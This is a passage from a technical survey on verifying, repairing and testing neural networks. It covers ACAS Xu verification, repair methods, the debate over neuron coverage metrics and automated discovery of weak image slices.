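| φ₃: intruder ahead and approaching, never clear of conflict | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| φ₄: intruder ahead and moving away more slowly, never clear of conflict | 42 | 0 | 0 |
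| φ₅: intruder near and approaching from the left, strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ₆: intruder far away, clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ₇: large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after weak left, clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| φ₉: intruder nearby after weak right, strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ₁₀: intruder far away, clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |

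Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of φ₂ turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" a bad score even when the intruder is far away. The solver had correctly found violations of a requirement that was itself mistaken. A verifier can establish whether any input fails the test c, but someone still has to decide whether c describes a real failure.

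The violation of φ₈ was a real fault because the network disagreed with the lookup table on the input the solver found. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error increase confidence in its proofs without guaranteeing them. The requirements cover only single advisories. Showing that two aircraft avoid each other would require proving that following a sequence of advisories keeps them apart.

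### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case.

The proof turns a well-known hard problem, called 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit is enough to compute

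y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If any entry is true, the sum is at least 1, so the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. "Not c" is written as 1 − c. The network adds up the y values of all the clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A few extra units force each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

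This result is about the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on seven tools. The tests included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and three of the tools answered all 100 correctly.

### What current tools can handle

Tools now check ACAS Xu much faster than Reluplex did. The competition used 186 combinations of network and requirement, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out, and gave each tool 116 seconds per combination. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Reluplex had needed 50 hours for φ₆ alone. Some of the speedup comes from newer hardware, but the algorithms have changed too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools now tend to combine linear bounds, like the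 sloping line in the small example, with repeated splitting, and run many calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Queries | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
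| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

As the last row shows, tools can now verify some properties of networks with 138 million weights. The VGG-16 queries test whether small changes to a given picture can alter its label, and some of them vary only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their queries let every pixel change slightly, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these queries, had removed those that a simple method could already prove. The size of the region of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. On one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.01 from a chosen input, and about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

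Only the control-system queries in the table cover the network's whole bounded input space. For the image networks, a proof covers inputs close to one picture, so a developer would need a separate proof for each picture.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In one set of 50 competition queries, each query had a deliberately hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the set, found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the queries as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one machine but satisfied it on another because of rounding. They want to eventually require tools to supply proofs, and research on generating these is growing.

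### From one counterexample to the whole failure set

When the solver returns x = 0.95 for the small network, we know that the failure set F is not empty, but F could be a thin strip around 0.95, everything above 0.9, or several separate intervals. Many verifiers stop after finding one such point because it settles whether a failure exists.

To map F exactly, a solver has to continue through all the remaining pieces after it finds the first failure, so this takes longer than finding one counterexample. The output is linear on each piece, so adding the failure condition as one more inequality gives the part that fails. In the example, 1 − x < 0.1 gives x > 0.9. The competition tool NNV can construct a network's complete set of counterexamples this way.

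Sometimes a developer only needs to know how large F is, for example to choose between two networks that both fail. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, study how to count the inputs that violate a requirement. One can make the count finite by restricting the inputs to a fine grid, or instead measure the share of the region that fails, which is 12.5% in the small example. They show that counting is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, instead of whether it has one. An exact count also answers the yes-or-no question, so counting is at least as hard, and for some problems it is much harder. They give an exact method and a faster randomised one whose bound on the count holds with a stated probability.

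Sampling can also produce a map of regions that are probably safe. Suppose a tester draws n random points from a box of inputs and all of them pass. If more than a share ε of the box were unsafe, this would happen with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that probability below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

When ε and δ are both 0.001, n is 6,905. If a box contains a failure, the tester cuts it in half and tests each half again. In the small example, halving the interval from 0.2 to 1 puts the cuts at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The three boxes between 0.2 and 0.9 pass, and everything in the box from 0.9 to 1 fails. Claims about many boxes at once need a smaller δ for each box, but this raises n only slowly. For 1,000 boxes, about 13,800 points per box are enough.

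The number of points needed does not depend on the number of input dimensions, but the number of boxes needed to follow the outline of F can grow very quickly with it. Each accepted box may also still contain a small unsafe pocket, so a safety requirement that must never fail still needs a verifier.

Sampling without a stated bound can be badly misleading. SobolBox, another tool in the competition, tests evenly spread points, improves some of them by local search, and reports a region as safe if it finds no failure. On 1,080 regions for two small sentence classifiers, it found counterexamples in 215 and reported about 800 as safe, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers of the kind that represents a sentence, but there may be no actual sentence that produces it.

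### Fixing one input and fixing a whole piece

The small network also shows what a developer can do with these results. Suppose the developer knows only that x = 0.95 fails, with f(0.95) = 0.05, and may change only the weight w. The output there is 0.95 − 0.45w, so raising it to 0.1 requires

w = 0.85 / 0.45 ≈ 1.889.

The reported input now passes, but the repair has removed only half of the failure set. Every x above 0.95 still fails, and f(1) is only about 0.056.

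A developer who knows the linear pieces can do better. Between 0.5 and 1 the output is a straight line, so if it is at least 0.1 at both ends, it is at least 0.1 everywhere in between. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.5 whatever w is. At x = 1 it is 1 − 0.5w, which reaches 0.1 when w = 1.8. Setting w to 1.8 removes all the failures, and the linear bound from earlier now proves that none remain without any splitting, since 0.225 − 0.125x is exactly 0.1 at x = 1.

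The repair also changes outputs that were already acceptable. At x = 0.75 the output rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the outputs for other values of x between 0.5 and 0.9 also shift slightly. The requirement permits this, but something else might depend on the original outputs. The developer could avoid the shift by adding a third unit, ReLU(x − 0.9), to the original network. The output then stays at 0.1 for x above 0.9 and is unchanged everywhere else. However, this makes the network larger, and the developer has to know exactly where the failures begin.

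### Repairs that come with a proof

Checking the end points worked because changing w left the boundary between the pieces at 0.5. In a network with several layers, changing a weight in an early layer moves the boundaries, so checking the corners of the old pieces is no longer enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur solved this problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) by running two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and determines which units are on. The second uses those on and off states to calculate the output, and the repair changes the weights in one layer of this second copy. The pieces then stay where they were, and the output at each corner is a linear function of the changed weights. Linear programming can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that makes every corner satisfy the requirement, or show that no such change exists.

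The repaired system is no longer an ordinary network, which can make it awkward to run with existing software. Later versions keep the original architecture by also constraining the units so that the network stays linear across each region under repair. Repairing the corners is then enough to repair the whole region again. The number of pieces and corners in a large region remains an obstacle, as it is in verification.

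REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), starts from a single failing input. It finds the linear piece that contains the input and builds a small patch network for that piece that runs alongside the original. The patch provably corrects the known failure and any undetected ones in the same piece, and it leaves outputs away from the piece unchanged. In the small example, a patch built from x = 0.95 alone would also correct everything else above 0.9, because all the failures happen to lie in one piece. The patched function stays continuous, so the correction has to fade out near the edge of the piece.

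This kind of repair does not generalise beyond the piece it patches. If F extends over thousands of pieces, the developer needs a counterexample from each.

### Repeating the search and the repair

The obvious way to collect those counterexamples is in a loop. The verifier finds a counterexample, the developer repairs the network to handle every counterexample found so far, and the verifier checks again. If the verifier eventually finds no more, its last check proves that the network meets its specification. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter studied whether this loop must end.

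They write the developer's real goal as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the network's weights, J(θ) for a cost such as the loss of ordinary accuracy, and s for a score that is negative when an output breaks the requirement. The goal is to

minimise J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

This problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input. In each round, the loop solves it with only the constraints for the counterexamples x₁, …, x_N found so far, in the hope that a finite number will be enough.

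Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear models and for a single ReLU unit, under mild conditions on the requirement, if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. They showed that it may run forever for neural networks with an unbounded input region. Practical requirements usually have bounded input regions, as in ACAS Xu, and whether the loop always ends for those was still an open question.

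Most verifiers return any counterexample they find instead of the worst one, and then the repair loop isn't guaranteed to finish for any type of model. In the small network, if the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the first repair sets w to 1.8 and the loop finishes. If it always returns the midpoint of the remaining failures instead, it first returns 0.95, and the repair leaves failures above 0.95. It then returns 0.975, and the repair leaves failures above 0.975. Each round halves the failure set, so w approaches 1.8 without reaching it.

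In experiments that included ACAS Xu networks, Boetius and colleagues never saw the loop run forever, and accepting any counterexample was usually faster than computing the worst one. The halving sequence depends on each repair just meeting the requirement at the counterexample. If every repair in the example aims for 0.11 there instead of 0.1, the loop finishes in the third round. It is therefore reasonable for a developer to use the loop with a small margin and a time limit, and to wait for the final proof before claiming success.

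### Results and side effects on ACAS Xu

Dong and colleagues applied their repair method to the ACAS Xu networks that violated at least one requirement. Within each part of the input region where verification fails, the method uses a heuristic to choose which units to adjust. The repaired system consists of the original network, modified copies of it, and gates that send each input to the copy responsible for its part of the region. Dong and colleagues report success on 98.46% of the ACAS Xu repair tasks, averaging 6.5 minutes per network. They also argue that changing only the output layer, as the change to w does in the small example, is too limited for networks like these.

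The gates prevent side effects in the parts that needed no repair, because the original network still handles those inputs. But two almost identical situations on either side of a boundary between parts can go to different copies, so the advisory may change abruptly as an aircraft crosses the boundary. REASSURE avoids such jumps by keeping the network's function continuous.

Repair can also change behavior that was already acceptable. Dong and colleagues use the ACAS Xu requirement φ₂ as their example, but 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested violated φ₂ in a way that turned out to be acceptable. A repair that makes φ₂ hold counts as a success, even though it may replace an acceptable score with one that nobody has examined. The 97.51% agreement between repaired and original networks does not show how much this matters, because it is an average over both the aircraft networks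 and the image classifiers.

ACAS Xu allows a better measure of a repair than agreement with the old network, because the lookup table still exists. A developer can compare the network's advisories with the table before and after the repair, and count how many the repair corrected and how many it made wrong.

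## Neuron coverage: measuring how much of a network has been tested

A verifier can prove facts about every input to a small aircraft network, but not about every photograph or text a larger network could receive. Testers of larger networks therefore rely on samples and use coverage metrics to judge how thorough a sample is. The usual metric for ordinary software is code coverage, and since 2017 researchers have tried to find an equivalent for neural networks.

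### Code coverage in ordinary software

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs at least once during testing. If the tests run 180 of a program's 200 lines, its line coverage is 90%. The other 20 lines may contain faults that the tests could not have revealed.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. If the input is a 32-bit number, random tests hit the right value about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a coverage report shows that the faulty line has never run, so the programmer can read the condition that leads to it and write a test that meets it.

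Running a line of code in a test does not show that the line is correct. For example, a line that divides a total by a count fails only when the count is zero, so a test that uses any other count will miss the error. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites research on ordinary software in which code coverage did not correlate with finding defects. Code coverage is most useful for showing which code has not been tested.

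Code coverage doesn't measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because every input runs the same few lines of arithmetic and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage on each of 15 networks with ten random inputs per network.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, which is another name for the units in a network's layers. An input activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold t. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. For a test set T and the set N of all neurons,

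NC(T) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x", which would count only the neurons that every test activates. The paper's wording elsewhere and the definition in *RobOT* (2021) both require just one test.

Here are the outputs of a network with four neurons on two tests.

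| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test 1 activates A and C, so coverage is 50%. Test 2 adds B, which raises coverage to 75%, and a tester would next look for an input that activates D. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. The same two tests give 100% at 0.25 and 25% at 0.75.

The argument for neuron coverage assumes that different neurons respond to different features of the input. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each picture activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. On average, two pictures of the same digit activated 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for two pictures of different digits.

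They also describe an imaginary network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reveal this, because few pictures contain a red nose. Neuron coverage might not lead a tester to it either. A picture of a red car can activate the neuron for red, and an ordinary face can activate the neuron for noses. Both neurons then count as covered, even though no test has shown the network a red nose.

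### How DeepXplore searched

DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It detects a failure when networks trained for the same task disagree about an input. If two networks classify a picture as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to label the picture to show this.

The search begins with a picture that all the networks label the same way, say as a car. DeepXplore picks one network j at random and changes the picture x to increase

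Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[car] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[car] + λ₂ · out(n, x).

Here Fₖ(x)[car] is the probability that network k assigns to "car", and n is a neuron that no test has activated yet. The sum keeps the other networks' probabilities for "car" high, the subtracted term lowers network j's probability, and the last term pushes n's activation towards its threshold. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these goals. The expression is differentiable, so DeepXplore can calculate its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. It then repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the expression until the networks disagree.

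Without limits, this could change the picture so much that it no longer shows a car. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering a small rectangle, or adding black specks like dirt on a lens.

DeepXplore does not detect a mistake that all the networks make. Gaps in shared training data can cause such mistakes. The three driving networks that Pei and colleagues tested were all trained on the same collection of road pictures, so if the collection lacked a kind of scene, none of the three would have been trained on it.

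### What DeepXplore found

From 2,000 starting pictures per network, DeepXplore found 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for the driving networks and 1,969 to 1,996 for three large image classifiers. On average, it took about a second per disagreement on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left in a scene, but steered right into a guard rail when the same scene was slightly darker.

The search was good at finding disagreements, but it is less clear how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues ran the search on digit networks with and without the coverage term, three times each. The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that the disagreements found with the term were more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much each picture had changed from the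 original, and a larger change does not necessarily reveal a different fault.

DeepXplore's results for networks that detect malicious PDF files show that full neuron coverage can guarantee little. The ordinary test set of 10,000 files already activated every neuron, yet each network misclassified between about 350 and 385 of those files. Starting from 2,000 files in the same set, DeepXplore found hundreds more inputs on which the networks disagreed. A developer who stopped testing at 100% coverage would have missed these additional inputs.

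Pei and colleagues also tried to repair three digit networks by adding 100 of the generated pictures, each labelled by majority vote, to the training data and training the networks further. This improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial pictures. The improvement is in average performance. To measure how well the repair generalised, they would have had to search for disagreements again.

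### Later metrics

Since a neuron can count as covered after one high value, researchers soon proposed finer measures. In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value each neuron reached on the training data, and used this range to define several metrics. Other researchers compared whole activation patterns or looked at relations between neurons.

| Metric | What the tests have to reach |
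|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A value above the threshold for each neuron |
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k intervals within a neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Values below and above the training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Values above the training range only |
| Surprise coverage | Each of several bands of distance from the training activations |
| Neural Coverage (NLC) | No fixed targets; the score measures how neuron values in each layer vary together |

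Suppose a neuron's values lie between 0 and 1 on the training data and a tester divides this range into ten equal intervals. Tests that produce 0.12, 0.15 and 0.93 cover two of the ten. Boundary coverage counts only values below 0 or above 1, so it includes none of these three. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes boundary coverage as a rough way to capture a network's behaviour in unusual cases.

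Surprise coverage is based on the distance between an input's pattern of activations and the patterns that the training data produced. A greater distance means a more surprising input, and a thorough test set should include inputs at many distances. The distance has no natural upper limit, so the tester has to choose one before dividing the range into bands.

The metrics in the table that set targets for individual neurons would not require a picture of a red nose. A metric could instead require every combination of active and inactive neurons, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more neurons are considered together. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million combinations for pairs and 1.3 billion for triples.

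### Does higher coverage find more failures?

By 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues had questioned neuron coverage in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, as had Dong, Zhang and colleagues in *There Is Limited Correlation Between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, this early work used standard adversarial attacks to create test sets and compared coverage only with defect detection.

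Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised coverage in a larger experiment. They took two standard attacks, which slightly change a picture so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards more even activation across each layer. They varied the settings to generate 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 pictures in total, for eight networks that classify pictures or steer cars. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage were better in three ways.

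| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeeded | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the pictures looked | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the outputs covered the possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Some of the negative correlations may come from the method, because an optimiser that has to raise coverage as well as cause a failure may do worse at causing failures, even if coverage itself does no harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they measured correlation, not causation, and they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against using coverage as the goal of test generation, and the experiment supports that warning well because the extra term makes coverage a goal.

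Yang, Shi and colleagues re-examined how coverage relates to model quality in 2022. A 2026 review of the field lists their study among those in which higher coverage was not reliably associated with a better model.

Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, so it is less informative about failures on ordinary inputs, such as a rare kind of vehicle that a driving network never learned to recognise. According to the same 2026 review, researchers have hardly evaluated coverage on non-adversarial inputs that cause mistakes.

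### A metric without thresholds

Yuan, Pang and Wang replied in 2023 that the problem was the existing metrics. Most of these use thresholds or intervals, which discard a neuron's exact output, and many treat neurons as independent even though they work together. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a better metric and proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which they said was the only metric to meet all eight.

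NLC uses covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so the score rises when tests produce widely spread values and when neurons move together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage metric, because adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

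Yuan and colleagues had partly anticipated this and proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the pair 10 and −10 comes first, the score is 100 and the other pair is ignored. If 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and the other pair raises it to 62.5. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

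They also found that the score has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. In every network they examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the earlier layers, which the formula was supposed to include, had little influence.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also dispute the experiments that favoured NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good metric must give a real test set a higher score than a set of the same size made by adding noise to 100 of its pictures. But a network may respond to those noisy copies in many ways. When Kim's team picked the 100 pictures from different parts of the test set, the noisy copies produced a range of neuron activity close to that of the full set.

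Another assumption was that ordinary test pictures must score higher than pictures altered by an attack that fails to change the network's answer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tested both kinds on 101 networks with planted faults. The ordinary pictures exposed 44 of the networks and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better tests, but it is enough to question a ranking that puts them lower by definition.

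Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had helped create surprise coverage, a rival metric. However, anyone can check the critics' main objections by repeating the variance calculation. The critics also accept that NLC may still be useful for guiding a test generator, and they did not object to that part of the original study.

### Coverage in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage metrics on transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, using small changes such as typing errors. The changes left the model's answers correct in one version and made them wrong in the other. For instance, a model that compares questions still answered correctly when "How" became "Htow", but answered wrongly when "medicine" became "medicwne".

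If coverage is sensitive to failures, adding the harmful changes should raise it much more than adding the harmless ones. The paper reports a difference of only 0.32% in its main finding and 0.28% elsewhere in its text, and the average difference in its table is about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are small compared with the effect of adding any altered text. In the table, the harmless changes raised coverage by 4.6 points on average and the harmful ones by 4.8. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but too weakly to help a tester find them.

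For example, the 5,000 texts that BERT, an early language model from Google, classified correctly already produced a neuron coverage of 100% to three decimal places at a threshold of 0.25. A developer testing with only those texts would have seen full coverage and no failures, even though thousands of slightly misspelt versions of them made the model fail.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 11 metric settings on three models, for a total of 33 configurations. In 26, real texts scored higher than sets made from altered copies of a few texts, and the larger of two such sets scored higher than the smaller. In 30, texts from two categories scored higher than the same number of texts from one category. The second result is stronger evidence because the first uses the ranking by diversity that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues criticised. A tester could reasonably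 use coverage to detect a repetitive test set.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. A program altered 1,000 starting texts to produce 10,000 new ones, and kept altering those that raised coverage.

| Search method | Texts that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
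| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The abstract reports a gain of 4.56%, which is the difference in percentage points between random changes (15.89%) and all three metrics together (20.45%). The guided search therefore found 29% more failures than random changes did. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but no results in the paper's tables produce that number, so 4.56 points is the figure to use. Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 points.

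Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to judge each output. Random changes would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 failures, around 2,900 more than guided changes need. If a program judges the outputs, running the extra texts may take less time than calculating coverage, which took about 265 seconds here and over two hours on tasks where the models generated text. But if a person needs 30 seconds to judge each output, guidance saves about 24 hours of work.

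### Covering the inputs instead of the neurons

A tester can also ignore the neurons and measure how much of the input space the tests have reached. The simplest way is to list features that people can name. Suppose a road scene has ten features, such as weather, time of day and type of road, and each has four possible settings. That makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, different scenes, so testers often settle for covering every pair of settings. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, which gives 720 combinations to cover. Each scene includes 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough.

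Covering every pair of feature values finds failures that depend on one or two features, but it can miss those that depend on three. If a car fails only with low sun, a wet road and a white lorry ahead, and one scene in 64 combines all three, a set of 30 random scenes would miss the failure about 62% of the time. A set chosen to cover pairs may not do much better.

Many inputs have no obvious list of features. Input domain coverage uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress each input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from them. The tester treats these numbers as the features and counts which combinations the tests include. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues report that this metric correlates strongly with finding faults. But the numbers often have no clear meaning, so a tester may not know what an uncovered combination looks like. The numbers also may not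 distinguish a kind of input that was missing from the autoencoder's training data from more familiar inputs.

Another method groups similar inputs and counts how many groups the tests reach. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues applied it to a standard test set of 10,000 small pictures and obtained 40 groups, so 40 pictures, one from each group, were enough for full coverage. If a network gets 5% of pictures wrong and the errors are spread evenly, it would still get all 40 right about 13% of the time.

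DeepHyperion, a test generator, produces a map whose axes are understandable features of the input. For handwritten digits, they might be the thickness and slant of the strokes. The tool alters existing tests to fill empty cells of the map, and in each cell it keeps the test that comes closest to making the network fail. A developer can then see where failures are concentrated, and a cell with many failures is a candidate for a slice. But if the failures depend on a feature that is not an axis, such as a gap in the stroke, they may be scattered over the whole map.

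### When full coverage would imply few failures

Suppose that a metric divides the input space X into m cells, and full coverage means at least one test in each cell. Let dᵢ be the probability that a real input falls in cell i, and rᵢ the failure rate within that cell. The overall failure rate is then

p = Σᵢ dᵢ rᵢ.

If all inputs in a cell pass or fail together, each rᵢ is either 0 or 1. One passing test in every cell then proves that p is zero, as long as the failure test is correct and the cells include every input that users might send.

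Neuron coverage falls far short of this. The small network from the aircraft section had two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), and its output had to be at least 0.1. A single test at x = 0.7 activates both units, so neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is 100%. The output is 0.3, which passes, but every input above 0.9 fails. Grouping inputs by which units are active would not help, because both units are also active at 0.95, which puts it in the same linear piece as 0.7.

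If inputs in a cell can differ, full coverage gives a much weaker guarantee. Assume that all m cells are equally likely and the tester draws one random input from each. The probability that every test passes is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₘ) ≤ (1 − p)ᵐ.

The right-hand side is the probability that m random tests find no failures, so the rule of three applies again and the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. With 1,000 cells, full coverage and no failures, up to about 3 in 1,000 uses could still fail. Testing by cell improves on random sampling only to the extent that the cells separate inputs that fail from inputs that pass. Even this bound requires each test input to be drawn at random from its cell, whereas a test generator may stop at the first input it finds there.

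A developer can check whether a metric has suitable cells by drawing several inputs from the same cell and comparing the results. If some inputs pass and others fail, the cell is too coarse for that kind of failure and the developer has to divide it further. If they all pass, the developer can draw more inputs to tighten the bound for that cell or, if the network is small enough, use a verifier to prove the whole cell is safe.

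## Image classifiers: finding weak groups of pictures and correcting them

An image classifier gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". The known failure is a wrong label, which a person can usually spot at a glance, but the developer does not know which kinds of picture get wrong labels. There are too many possible pictures to test them all. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. Developers therefore start from the mistakes a network makes on a labelled collection and look for slices, which are groups of pictures that share a feature and on which the network does worse than average.

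*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some networks for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Such a network often misses patients who have no drain yet, and for them a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A developer could find this weakness by comparing accuracy on X-rays with and without drains, but the X-rays usually aren't labeled that way, and the average accuracy hides the errors on untreated patients.

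### How Domino groups the failures

Domino looks for such slices automatically, in three steps. It first gives each picture an embedding, much as a language model does for each token. For photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP embeds pictures and text in the same space, so the embedding of a bird photograph is close to that of the words "a photo of a bird".

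Domino then sorts the pictures into groups that look alike and that the classifier treats in the same way. Write zᵢ for the embedding of picture i, yᵢ for its correct label and ŷᵢ for the label the classifier gave it. Domino looks for groups S₁, S₂, … that make the following sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of pictures in group j. The next factor measures how typical the picture's embedding is of that group, and the bracket measures how typical its correct and predicted labels are. The algorithm starts with rough groups, then repeatedly works out how well each picture fits each group and adjusts the groups.

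γ sets how much the labels count. Suppose a picture looks twice as typical of group A as of group B, but its combination of correct and predicted label is eight times as typical of B. If the groups are equally large, A fits better by 2 to 1 when γ = 0, because only appearance counts, and B fits better by 4 to 1 when γ = 1. Without the labels, Domino would group all X-rays without drains together, but the labels let it separate out the collapsed lungs that the network classified as healthy.

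In the last step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of misclassified birds might just be "bird".

### A benchmark with known slices

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known slice where the network did badly. They made some slices by leaving only a few examples of a subclass in the training data, some by making two features occur together, and some by giving one subclass wrong labels. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases they simulated the network's predictions and scattered the errors outside the known slice at random, so that Domino was unlikely to find another real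 slice.

Domino identified the known slice in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods identified it in at most 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35–41% of cases, depending on how the slice was made.

Domino therefore missed most of the slices, even though every case contained one. The measure of success was also lenient. It counted only the ten pictures that Domino placed most firmly in a group, so a method could score perfectly by finding ten members of a slice that has thousands. On photographs where two features occurred together, as drains and collapsed lungs do, simply sorting pictures by their correct and predicted labels worked better than Domino's clustering.

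### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A developer who receives a group of pictures still has to decide what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They showed 15 computer science students 12 groups of 20 pictures each, in which a network had to detect an object such as a giraffe or a train. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the network's mistakes, and the students did not know which.

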